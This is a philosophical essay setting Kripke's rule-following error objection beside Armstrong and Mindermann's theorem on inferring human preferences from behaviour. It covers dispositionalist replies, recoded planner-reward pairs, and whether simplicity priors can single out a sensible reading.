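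Berg finds a rival to addition even for speakers who never slip. Temporal quaddition follows quaddition on the speaker's prime-numbered attempts (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and addition on all the others. If someone who always answers 125 to 68 + 57 means temporal quaddition, they are wrong on 25 of the first 100 attempts. Primes become rarer, so they are wrong on fewer than 8 per cent of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. Temporal quaddition therefore passes the stability test too.

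A dispositionalist could break the tie by choosing the function that makes the speaker wrong least often. This rule would select addition, on which the speaker makes no errors. But it would also select no-carry addition for the shopkeeper, since he is never wrong on that interpretation.

### Fodor's appeal to science

Dispositionalists answered Kripke's finitude objection differently, by saying that people would add even enormous numbers if their brains were large enough and they lived long enough. Kripke asked how anyone could know what would happen if his own brain were stuffed with extra matter, and thought such speculation "should be left to science fiction writers and futurologists."

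Jerry Fodor replied in 1990 that scientists speculate in this way all the time. On his view, people with unlimited memory could, other things being equal, compute m + n for any m and n. Physicists similarly use laws about perfectly elastic molecules, which could exist only in a world without electrical forces. They can't say what else would be true in such a world, but they accept the laws. Boghossian agrees that we can know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure without knowing everything else that would be true if ideal gases existed.

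There must be some limit on this idealization, however. Boghossian notes that a tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't give actual tortoises the ability to overtake hares. Kowalenko makes the more general point in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* (2003) that any ascription of a disposition comes out true under just the right ideal conditions. Boghossian concedes that nobody has a systematic account of which idealizations are allowed, but thinks it is up to Kripke to show that unlimited memory isn't one of them.

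Martin Kusch took up Kripke's side in 2005. His model of a legitimate idealization is the ideal gas law, in which P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T temperature:

PV = nRT

As Kowalenko reports, Kusch picks out three features of this law. It belongs to a system of laws, the kinetic theory of gases. It approximates the real world, in that measurements of real gases come close to the values it predicts. And physicists can make it more accurate by removing the idealizations. The van der Waals equation does this by adding one term for the attraction between molecules and another for the space they take up:

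(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

According to Kusch, Fodor's law about adding has none of these features. It belongs to no established theory. Actual people fall far short of its predictions, because addition is defined for numbers much larger than the number of atoms in the universe. For the same reason, it is unclear what a more realistic version would look like.

Kowalenko rejects all three as general requirements. Scientists often discover a law before the system it belongs to, so under the first requirement they couldn't accept anything really new. The other two fit what philosophers of science call Galilean idealization. Galileo rolled hard bronze balls down smooth wooden grooves, and the smoother he made them, the closer his measurements came to the law for a perfect ball on a perfect slope. But many idealizations don't work this way. Kowalenko borrows an example from Ronald Laymon, in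 which a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first ninety-nine are equally strong and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong. A scientist who discovers them one at a time gets a total that alternates between one unit and zero for ninety-nine steps. Each step makes the description more realistic, but the prediction becomes correct only at the last one.

Kowalenko argues that some idealizations aim to isolate a real component of a system rather than approximate the behavior of the whole. Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds information while a person thinks, from a person's grasp of arithmetic. In one study Kowalenko cites, older children answered faster than younger ones but not more accurately, which suggests that their memory had become more efficient while their understanding had stayed much the same. Kowalenko compares human memory to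 a speed limiter on a powerful car, which keeps the car from ever going faster than a weaker one even though its engine is more powerful.

On this view, people make more errors on larger problems because they are adding with limited memory. The rival hypothesis is that they are correctly computing a function that stops, or changes, at some large number. Kowalenko prefers addition partly because it is simpler, which raises the separate question of whether simplicity can decide what someone means. The error rates also come from only a few kinds of small problem, in two different experiments, so by themselves they are weak evidence about enormous numbers. But the argument succeeds as a reply to Kusch, because an idealization can be legitimate even though nobody's behaviour comes close to it. Cheng (2009), in *Semantic Dispositionalism, Idealization, and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, also rejects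 Kusch's contrast, arguing that dispositionalism and the sciences resemble each other on each feature Kusch lists.

This defence answers the finitude objection and explains errors that come from running out of memory, but it doesn't explain the shopkeeper's errors. He gets 4,321 + 1,234 right, because no column comes to more than 9, and gets the much shorter sum 19 + 19 wrong. Unlimited memory wouldn't change either answer. If a psychologist isolated the part of his mind that does the adding, they would find a procedure for addition without carrying. Idealizing him as someone who carries would be like idealizing the tortoise as bigger and faster.

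Kusch's argument about laws with an "other things being equal" clause does bear on error. He holds that such laws may ignore botched experiments and random interference, but not systematic exceptions that anyone can reproduce. The proposed law that people think "horse" only when there is a horse nearby has endless systematic exceptions, because endless combinations of beliefs would make someone think "horse" when there was none. Kowalenko answers that this standard would rule out most of social science. For instance, people generally do what they believe will get them what they want, but countless other beliefs and desires can stop them. Kusch sees this difficulty and allows such laws if they describe a single underlying disposition that others often mask. That makes dispositional laws acceptable in general, but it doesn't settle which disposition underlies the shopkeeper's sums.

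### Båve's easier tasks

In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve agrees that error and finitude refute the theory Kripke attacked. People can mean prime by "prime" without being disposed to say of every number whether it is prime, and Båve thinks it is just as implausible to require that people who mean plus by "plus" be disposed to give every sum. A dispositional theory should require only something so easy that people who understand the word hardly ever fail to do it.

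Båve works this out for the concept AND. A person has this concept if they have some concept c that meets two conditions. First, if they considered inferring p, or inferring q, from "p c q", they would do so immediately. Second, if they considered inferring "p c q" from p and q together, they would do so immediately. Both conditions apply only when the person takes a suitable amount of time and has no motivating reason against the inference, meaning a reason, good or bad, that moves them not to make it.

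These provisos replace a long list of normal conditions. Sentences too long for a person to think about are not counterexamples, because the person never considers the inference. Philosophers with an unusual theory of logic may refuse the inference, but their theory gives them a motivating reason to do so. Båve suggests that anyone sober enough to consider such a simple inference is sober enough to make it.

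The remaining exceptions are failures in the brain, such as a neuron that doesn't fire when it should. Båve declines to add a condition that rules out malfunctions. A brain malfunctions only by failing to do what it is supposed to do, which here would be to make these inferences, so the condition would make the theory trivial. Båve instead requires that the two conditions hold sufficiently often over a long enough period. How often is sufficient is vague, and Båve thinks having a concept is vague in the same way.

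For AND, this is a serious answer to both error and finitude. If someone regularly failed to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", without any reason for holding back, we would have little reason to credit them with the concept. The theory has to rule out persistent mistakes about inferences this basic, but few people would object to that.

Båve doesn't develop a theory of addition, but suggests in a note that an easy inference might serve the same purpose. Told that a group contains m things of one kind and n of another, with no overlap between the kinds, a person infers that the two kinds together make m + n things. If the shopkeeper has 19 hens and 19 ducks, he will agree at once that he has 19 + 19 birds. If "+" meant no-carry addition, he would be agreeing that he has 28 birds, when he has 38. On this test he means addition, so his answer of 28 is a mistake. The test gives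 this intuitive result without idealizing his arithmetic.

The sceptic can still ask what the words in the test mean, as Kripke's sceptic asked about "count". "There are 38 birds" must mean that there are 38, not some number that agrees with 38 only in the cases the shopkeeper has met. Båve's conditions also mention beliefs, inferences and reasons. A theory of one concept can do this, but Boghossian requires an explanation of content that doesn't assume states that already have content. For sentences too long to consider, the theory depends on what people would infer if they could consider them, which brings back part of the idealization that Fodor defended.

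### Mistakes as conflicts

The hens and ducks help because they bring in something the shopkeeper does besides sums. Jackman bases a whole approach on this. On this view, all of a speaker's past uses and dispositions contribute to what the speaker means, so there is no need to find a privileged set of dispositions. A mistake is a disposition that conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched. For example, someone may call a distant, badly lit raccoon a cat. They would call it a raccoon up close in better light, and they don't believe that cats turn into raccoons when approached, so "cat" was a mistake.

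The shopkeeper says that 19 + 10 is 29 and 19 + 19 is 28, so he gets a smaller total when he adds the larger number. If he also believes that adding more eggs to a basket leaves more eggs in it, and would recheck a bill after counting 38 eggs, then his answer of 28 conflicts with much else that he is disposed to say and do. A second shopkeeper might give the same answer to every sum but count 38 eggs and see nothing to correct, because he never meant "+" to tell him how many eggs there are. He may well mean no-carry addition. A theory based only on answers to sums would have to assign both men the same meaning.

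Jackman adds that Kripke's sceptic can't dismiss dispositions merely because some of them are mistaken. Past uses can be mistaken too. If the possibility of error made evidence worthless, the sceptic could claim that the speaker had always meant "fuss", a function that gives 0 for every pair of numbers, and had got every sum wrong.

This answers the error objection better than a list of normal conditions does, because it allows for errors that are stable, general and made in good light. It does less to address finitude, which Jackman accepts is a real issue. It also needs a principle for weighing dispositions against one another. Jackman calls this principle "Charity" and mentions several candidates, such as making as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible, or making the speaker as rational or as psychologically typical as possible.

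These can give different results. Suppose the first shopkeeper does hundreds of sums a week and hardly ever counts his eggs. If every belief counts equally, no-carry addition may make the most of his beliefs true, because it makes all his sums right. Jackman would give more weight to central beliefs, and the belief that adding more gives more looks central. Typicality also favours addition, because far more people forget to carry than use "+" for a different operation.

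## How the theorem and the error objection match, and where they differ

The shopkeeper who answers 28 and the woman who takes her pills early raise the same problem. An observer has to work out from someone's behavior both what standard the person is aiming at and how they fall short of it. Changing the symbols turns one argument into the other.

Let D be a speaker's full pattern of answers, which gives, for any numbers x and y, the answer that the speaker would give to "x + y". Let f be the function that the speaker means by "+". A performance profile, e, takes any function that the speaker might mean and returns the answers that they would then give. It represents all the speaker's skill, carelessness and bad habits, as a planner does for an agent. An observer can see only D, and a pair (e, f) fits it if

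e(f) = D

The shopkeeper's D gives 28 for 19 + 19. Either f is addition and e drops every carry, or f is addition without carrying and e changes nothing.

Theorem 1 still holds when functions replace rewards and answers replace policies, because its proof doesn't rely on any fact about rewards or policies. For every pattern of answers D and every function f, there is a performance profile e such that e(f) = D. One such profile returns D whatever the speaker means. And for every profile e, and every D that e returns for at least one function, there is a function f such that e(f) = D. The shopkeeper's answers therefore fit even the hypothesis that he means multiplication.

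| Inferring what someone values | Inferring what someone means |
|---|---|
| Policy, π | Pattern of answers, D |
| Reward function, R | Function meant, f |
| Planner, p | Performance profile, e |
| Compatible pair, p(R) = π | Compatible pair, e(f) = D |
| Wants exactly what they do (greedy pair) | Means exactly what they answer and never errs |
| Wants nothing (indifferent pair) | Means nothing and merely emits answers |
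| Wants the opposite and always fails (sign flip) | Means "sum plus one" and always subtracts one |
| Normative assumption about the planner | Account of normal conditions |
| Regret | No counterpart |

The simple dispositionalism that Kripke attacked is the counterpart of the greedy pair. On this view, f equals D and e changes nothing, so whatever answer the speaker is disposed to give is right. In revealed preference theory, economists similarly assume that people choose rationally, and infer their preferences from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation, but they object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail, which is Kripke's error objection applied to wants.

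The indifferent pair corresponds to a speaker who means nothing by "+" and produces answers as a parrot might. A reward function of zero makes every action equally good, so its exact counterpart is a rule that allows every answer to every sum. A commenter on Armstrong's blog post about the theorem took this view of a simple machine in the post, comparing it to a retractable pen. A button determines whether the pen leaves marks, but nobody wonders what the pen values. Armstrong replied by asking what something would need before we could talk about its values, since many unexamined human values are also swayed by considerations that may be irrelevant. Armstrong and Mindermann treat indifference as one candidate among many, whereas Kripke's sceptic concludes that no speaker means anything by "+", a conclusion Kripke himself found intolerable.

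### Recoding a compatible pair

Both proofs use a device that ignores its input. A more general result shows that the ambiguity would remain even if we banned such devices.

Let σ be a one-to-one relabelling of reward functions. It replaces each reward function with another (or with itself), and every reward function replaces exactly one. Its inverse, σ⁻¹, restores the originals. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (p∘σ⁻¹, σR), where p∘σ⁻¹ is the planner that first undoes the relabelling and then applies p:

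(p∘σ⁻¹)(σR) = p(σ⁻¹(σR)) = p(R) = π

The new planner depends on its input as much as the old one did, and it can produce exactly the same policies. If p is a detailed model of how people pursue what they want, p∘σ⁻¹ is a detailed model too.

The sign flip is the case σR = −R. A sign flip is its own inverse, so the new planner returns p(−R) for any R. This is how Armstrong and Mindermann define −p, so the recoded pair is (−p, −R).

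Another case is a speaker who means "sum plus one" by "+" and always subtracts one. We get this case by recoding a speaker who means addition and never errs, where answers can be any integer. If σ adds one to every value of a function, the recoded profile subtracts one from every value of the function meant. Asked for 68 + 57, the recoded speaker should say 126 but says 125. If this speaker had meant multiplication, the same profile would have made every product one too small. The shopkeeper could likewise mean "sum plus one", subtract the one and then drop the carry, and he would still answer 28.

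Recoding can make any reward function R′ fit if σ swaps R and R′ and leaves all the others alone. The new planner differs from p for at most two reward functions. In the working-day example, R gives 1 for working, and p picks the better action in the morning and always rests in the evening. Suppose R′ gives 1 for resting. After the swap, someone who wanted to rest all day would work in the morning, and someone who wanted to work all day would rest. Like quaddition, this planner has an exception exactly where the fit requires one, and an observer could fairly call it contrived. The sign flip has no such exception, since it treats every reward function alike.

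Rival readings can also be natural. Armstrong gives the example of a chess program that holds on to its bishops. It may be playing to keep them, or to win with code that overrates bishops.

Watching more people would not rule out the recodings, even if the observer could assume that everyone had the same planner. That assumption rules out the planner used to prove Theorem 1, because that planner would make everyone behave alike. But if p turns each person's reward function R_i into that person's policy π_i, then p∘σ⁻¹ turns σR_i into π_i for everyone. A whole town could therefore want the opposite of what it gets, just as a whole community could mean "sum plus one" and subtract one by mistake.

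To rule out a recoding, an observer has to assume something about which reward functions go with which policies. One such assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. A policy that beats chance under R does worse than chance under −R, so at most one of the two reward functions can satisfy the assumption. Similarly, assuming that speakers usually give the right answer would exclude the one who means "sum plus one". Both assumptions are sensible, but behaviour alone cannot confirm them, because judging whether someone does well or badly requires a standard.

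### Why no test separates the pairs

A planner specifies what a person would do with any values they might have, but behaviour shows only what they do with the values they actually have. On the six-hour reading, for example, the woman wants a pill every six hours but takes one every five, because she goes by a watch that shows six hours when five have passed. If she had wanted one every five hours, she would have taken one every four hours and ten minutes. On the five-hour reading, she wants a pill every five hours and takes it on time. The two readings differ on what a woman who wanted five-hour intervals would do, but an observer who doesn't know what she wants can't tell whether she is such a woman.

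Trying to change someone's values and watching what happens doesn't help an observer infer them, as a machine in Armstrong's post shows. The machine presses one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a third button, X, and then it switches to a second button. Pressing X again switches it back. One account is that the machine wants to press the first button and X overrides that preference, like coercive brain surgery. Another is that it wants to press the second, and X frees it from something like a tiresome social obligation. A third is that X changes what it wants. All three accounts fit the machine's complete algorithm.

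Suppose a speaker gives sums until a bell rings, then gives answers that fit quaddition until it rings again. The bell may cause errors in someone who means addition, stop the errors of someone who means quaddition, or change what the speaker means. Likewise, an observer can learn about the planner from an experiment on someone's values only if the observer already knows that the experiment changed the values and not the planner.

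Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested watching people learn. Suppose a toddler has a cupcake and a cricket within reach, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the toddler reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. An observer who assumes that people learn from repetition can conclude that the toddler prefers cupcakes. Nearly everyone would accept that assumption, but it is still an assumption about the planner. On the sign-flipped reading, the toddler prefers crickets and becomes less likely to choose them with practice. Both readings fit the toddler's whole policy, which already includes all fifty choices.

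Armstrong compares this situation to one in physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Imagine a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. It might be much less plausible from the start, but no data would ever change the odds between the two theories. Compatible pairs are "prediction-identical" in the same sense. Both give the observed policy a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds after seeing it are the odds from before:

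P(p, R | π) / P(p′, R′ | π) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)

A physicist who only wanted predictions could use either theory. Someone who wanted to help the toddler could not be so relaxed about crickets.

### The cost of misreading someone

The clearest difference between the theorem and Kripke's argument is the practical importance of choosing the right pair. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts his "preference stance" with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. The purpose of the preference stance is to find out what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences.

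Regret measures how much value is lost when a helper gets the person's preferences wrong. Suppose the person in the working-day example wants to work all day but gets tired, so that the best day is worth 2. A helper who assumes that the person wants exactly what they do will leave the day as it is, which is worth 1, so the regret is 1. A helper who adopts the sign-flipped reading will arrange a day of rest, which is worth 0, so the regret is 2.

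Kripke's argument has no equivalent measure. We could count how often the shopkeeper's answers differ from the function he means, but that wouldn't measure what he loses when someone else misunderstands him, because the loss depends on what he values as well as on what he means. If a till charged 28 for his 19 + 19, the missing 10 would be a loss to him only because he wants customers to pay for everything they take.

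### Error without finitude

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The corresponding observer of a speaker would know what answer the speaker would give to every sum, including sums too long to read in a lifetime. Kripke's finitude objection was that no actual speaker has a disposition to answer sums that long.

Simon Blackburn tried to fill the gap by comparing speakers to ordinary objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replied that the glass could keep its physical nature on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could handle enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. If Boghossian is right, a complete D describes an imaginary speaker.

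With performance profiles, we can separate the problem of finitude from the problem of error. Let e_N be the profile of someone who gives the correct answer for numbers up to N and no answer for anything larger. If a speaker has this profile, their answers fit every function that agrees with addition up to N. Because of finitude, then, an observer can't determine the function even if they know the profile. The problem of error is that the observer doesn't know the profile. A complete D would remove the problem of finitude, but by Theorem 1 the problem of error would be as bad as before.

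The match is looser for people who never make mistakes. If an infallible speaker answers every sum, f must equal D, and the observer has found the function. But an infallible agent's complete behaviour would still leave the older ambiguities that Amin and Singh described. A function such as addition picks out one right answer to each sum, whereas a reward function also specifies how much better one action is than another, which choices don't fully reveal.

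Armstrong later turned to a problem much closer to finitude. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) is about how an AI should extend a concept to situations unlike any it has met. Examples include the concept of mass after the discovery of special relativity, and a picture of an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread that may or may not count as a hot dog. This is the problem of the tabair, and knowing how people classified earlier sausages doesn't solve it.

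### Inference and fact

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as a limit on what an observer can infer, while the sceptic's conclusion is about which facts exist. In a survey of the debate, Reiland interprets Kripke's main challenge as a demand to explain what it is for an expression to have one meaning for a speaker rather than another.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson connect the two kinds of claim in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*. They discuss an ideal interpreter who knows every physical truth about a woman called Karla and tries to deduce what she believes, wants and means. Philosophers such as David Lewis and Donald Davidson used this story to ask how physical facts determine facts about minds. A perfect reasoner can deduce whatever its premises entail, so if the interpreter can't deduce what Karla wants from the physical truths about her and principles that apply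 to everyone, those truths and principles don't entail it.

By the same reasoning, the theorem implies that the facts about someone's policy do not by themselves entail that person's reward function. This is one step in Kripke's argument, which proceeds by elimination. Besides dispositions, Kripke considers whether a speaker could mean addition by having a special inner experience, a mental picture, a grasp of an abstract object or a primitive mental state unlike any other. He argues on the sceptic's behalf that none of these is enough. The theorem doesn't support these further steps, because policies don't include experiences or mental pictures.

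Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's own result is the closest in philosophy to the theorem. Lewis and Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a rational person's preferences depend on probability multiplied by utility. A 60 per cent chance of something worth 50 and a 40 per cent chance of something worth 75, for example, both come to 30. Even if Karla satisfies all of Jeffrey's axioms and the interpreter knows every choice she is disposed to make, the interpreter often can't tell which of two things she considers more likely. The two might be that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career.

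In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Karla's beliefs belong to her planner, since they help to determine how she acts on her wants. Her choices leave both her planner and her reward function uncertain, although she never chooses irrationally. An observer who uses Leonard Savage's stricter theory can identify a single set of beliefs, but only by assuming that the agent meets conditions that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue no actual person meets. For instance, the agent must have preferences about acts that would lead to the same result whether or not a meteorite had killed everyone.

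### Justifying an answer

Kripke requires a fact about meaning both to select the right function and to show why the speaker is justified in answering 125. Without that justification, the answer would be a guess that happened to be correct.

Philosophers disagree about how to understand this second requirement. Many have taken Kripke to hold that meaning something by a word creates an obligation to use it in a certain way, whatever the speaker wants. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had in mind only a conditional "should", meaning that speakers should answer 125 if they intend to keep to what they meant before.

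Armstrong and Mindermann's framework has a counterpart to a conditional "should". If R represents what the woman wants, she should follow the best policy for R, and regret measures how far she falls short. So this part of the normativity objection fits the translation fairly well, if we read it as Kripke himself explained it.

Other readings of the requirement are harder to translate into the theorem's terms. Martin Kusch takes Kripke to require that a speaker who means addition be guided by that state, and so be able to cite it to justify the answer. In the theorem, any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner, so a planner need not involve any guidance. The theorem therefore applies to a calculator or a thermostat as well as to a person, while the requirement of guidance makes sense only for someone who acts for reasons.

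The two problems also differ in who faces the question. Kripke's sceptic challenges the speaker, and people usually know what they mean without studying their own past answers. Wright thinks a central task is to explain how speakers can have this authority, given that what they mean has to fit what they would go on to do. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an outside observer instead, and they don't let the person's own account settle the matter, partly because something as trivial as the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. The woman may say that she wants a pill every six hours, and most people would believe her. In the theorem, her saying so is part of her policy, so each compatible pair has to fit both her statement and her pill-taking.

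### Related work on rules and machines

Armstrong and Mindermann cite Hume but not Kripke or Wittgenstein, and no published work seems to match their theorem with the error objection. The case for the match therefore rests on the argument itself. Philosophers working on rule-following have come close to making the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Warren's theory on the grounds that a speaker who reliably gives sums could mean any of infinitely many other functions and be answering incorrectly. This is the first half of Theorem 1 in the special case where D is addition, although the entry has no general notion of a performance profile. The entry also notes that arguments about following rules extend to desires and other mental states with content, so Kripke's problem covered desires from the beginning.

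Most writers who apply Wittgenstein or Kripke to AI address a different problem. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) argue that any rule people give to a machine is open to endless interpretations. They compare this to a problem in American football, where players once linked arms in a V-shaped "flying wedge" and charged down the field in front of the ball carrier. The rules allowed it, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull. They conclude that people interpret rules using values that the rules don't contain.

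Badea and Artus start from a stated rule and ask what a machine will do with it, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann start from behaviour and ask which preferences produced it. Badea and Artus's problem is closer to the sceptic's question about what "count" means than to the error objection, since the players in the wedge were not making mistakes in following the rules. But a programmer who responded to Badea and Artus by having a machine learn the missing values from human behaviour would face the problem the theorem identifies.

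Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use Kripke to ask what rule a language model has learned. In their version, the model's training data replace the speaker's past sums. Even perfect success on a finite set of examples fits many rules that differ on other examples, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that the model has learned the intended rule. They found that models trained on addition were almost always right for numbers of the lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed for longer ones. Six existing methods for improving performance on longer numbers did not eliminate the collapse, though many helped.

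This use of Kripke is about finitude, and it takes the correct function for granted. Barman and colleagues want the model to add, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. An observer trying to learn someone's values doesn't already know the right answers.

Error does enter their argument when they interpret the collapse. They expect a system that has learned addition to extend it to longer numbers, or at worst to get gradually less accurate as it runs into limits of memory or precision. They take a sudden collapse as evidence that the model learned regularities specific to its training data. But a system that had learned addition would give the same answers if its performance profile produced correct sums up to a certain length and nonsense beyond it. The premise that competent adders fail gradually may well be right, and studies of how these models work could support it. However, it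 is an assumption about e that the models' answers alone can't establish.

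## Whether simplicity can pick out the right reading

Many of the rival readings so far look contrived. Quaddition needs a special clause for large numbers, and someone who always fails at what they try to do would need a very peculiar mind. Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, a preference called Occam's razor. Many people answer Kripke's sceptic the same way. They say that addition is simpler than quaddition, so the speaker meant addition.

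Researchers in machine learning use the razor too. Several no-free-lunch theorems show that no method of learning or search beats the others on average over all possible problems. Researchers generally escape these theorems by assuming that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption doesn't help an observer work out what someone values.

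### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, but a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits prints them.

An observer can use this measure to assign each compatible pair a probability before seeing any behaviour. In the usual version, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so a pair that needs 10 more bits than another starts out about a thousand times less likely.

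But the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account of a person and every other account takes a very long program. Changing the language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but this constant can be as large as you like. In ordinary science the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because evidence that favours one hypothesis eventually outweighs any fixed advantage the language gives another. Compatible pairs all fit a person's behaviour perfectly, so no amount of behaviour can outweigh the advantage a language gives one of them.

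Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can perform certain simple operations with short programs. These include running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, building the indifferent planner or the reward function R_π from a policy, and putting a minus sign in front of both members of a pair. Combinations of these operations convert any compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negative. A language L is c-reasonable if none of these four conversions ever adds more than c to a pair's complexity. If K_L is complexity in L and F is any of the conversions, then for every pair (p, R),

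K_L(F(p, R)) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c

This is a modest requirement. In most programming languages, for example, the greedy planner's search for the highest reward needs little more than a loop and a comparison. But Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c should be, and they acknowledge that how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

### Propositions 7 and 8

According to Proposition 7, if the language is c-reasonable, each of the three degenerate pairs is within c of the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy. To prove it, take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it may be. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and from π we can build the indifferent pair. The whole conversion adds at most c, so

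K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_min + c

where K_min is the complexity of the simplest compatible pair. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. In effect, the program for the indifferent pair can contain the best available explanation of the person, with a few extra lines that present the result as something the person does without wanting anything.

Proposition 8 is about the sign flip. For any compatible pair (p, R),

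|K_L(−p, −R) − K_L(p, R)| ≤ c

Adding the two minus signs increases the complexity by at most c. Adding them again restores the original pair and also increases the complexity by at most c, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

A pair whose complexity is within c of the minimum can still be much less probable than the simplest pair. Suppose the simplest pair takes a million bits and the indifferent pair takes 20 more. The proportional difference is tiny, but an observer who halves the probability for each extra bit will favour the simplest pair by about a million to one. Proposition 7 therefore doesn't show that a preference for simplicity would lead an observer to a degenerate pair. That depends on how complex the sensible pair is, which the proposition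 doesn't cover.

### The conjecture about the sensible pair

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They defend the conjecture with three mostly informal arguments. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem already.

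The first argument is that human irrationality is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A sensible pair has to specify how strong anchoring is for this person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer with such a pair could calculate the person's regret in every state. For the degenerate pairs this calculation is trivial, because regret is either always zero or the same at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging rationality to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to program.

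They then argue that much of this detail is missing from the policy. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. An account of someone's biases therefore also contains information about the culture and history of the person giving it.

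The last argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an indication rather than a proof.

### Counting running time

Perhaps a different measure of simplicity would do better. The greedy pair is short but slow, because its planner checks the reward of every action and R_π runs the whole policy for each check. With ten actions, the program runs the policy ten times to make one choice. An observer could penalise this by adding the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program.

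Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it is about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair can be almost as fast if planners can read a reward function's code, because a greedy planner could then detect that R_π is only a wrapper around the policy and run the policy directly.

Penalising the complexity of only one member of the pair doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them. In the working-day example, one mixture is a person who works in the morning out of habit, without wanting anything, and in the evening wants exactly the rest they take.

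### Would the argument defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the world, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This division also has degenerate versions, in which the initial conditions could be an empty void and the only law "E happens", or the initial conditions could be the whole of E and the laws could do nothing. Both versions can be written by adding a little code to the shortest program that generates E.

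Kokotajlo also found parallels to the three arguments for the conjecture. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated. They contain information that the history of the world doesn't, such as what would have happened if things had started differently. And physicists have long been looking for them and haven't finished. Yet many people trust simplicity to lead physicists to the true laws.

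Kokotajlo also pointed out that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. Suppose the most compact description of someone's behaviour consists of a description of what they want and a description of how they pursue it. The indifferent pair would then have to contain both descriptions plus the extra lines, and an observer working upwards from the shortest programs would reach the sensible pair first. This is consistent with Proposition 7. It is also consistent with the first argument for the conjecture, because a pair can be extremely complex and still be simpler than every alternative. Kokotajlo didn't believe that the sensible pair was the shortest, and he suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, but he objected that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't shown that it was.

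Armstrong agreed that the propositions have much stronger formal support than the conjecture. He said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that an observer who also excluded all the pairs similar to them would in effect have specified the sensible pair by hand.

Armstrong also tried to strengthen the conjecture. Anyone who has the sensible pair can calculate both the person's policy and their regret in every state, so the pair must contain enough information for both. He compared this to two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. If the pictures are at least partly independent, the second file has to be larger.

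Kokotajlo objected that this comparison assumes what it is meant to prove. If the shortest program for the policy works by applying the person's biases to their wants, then anyone with that program already has what they need to calculate regret, and the second picture adds almost no complexity. Armstrong answered that nobody has found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, which is evidence that there isn't one.

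People's failure to find a sensible pair is weak evidence about how short its description would be. One simple method would be to find the shortest program that produces the policy and see whether it divides into wants and biases. Nobody has tried this, because nobody has a complete human policy and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every object.

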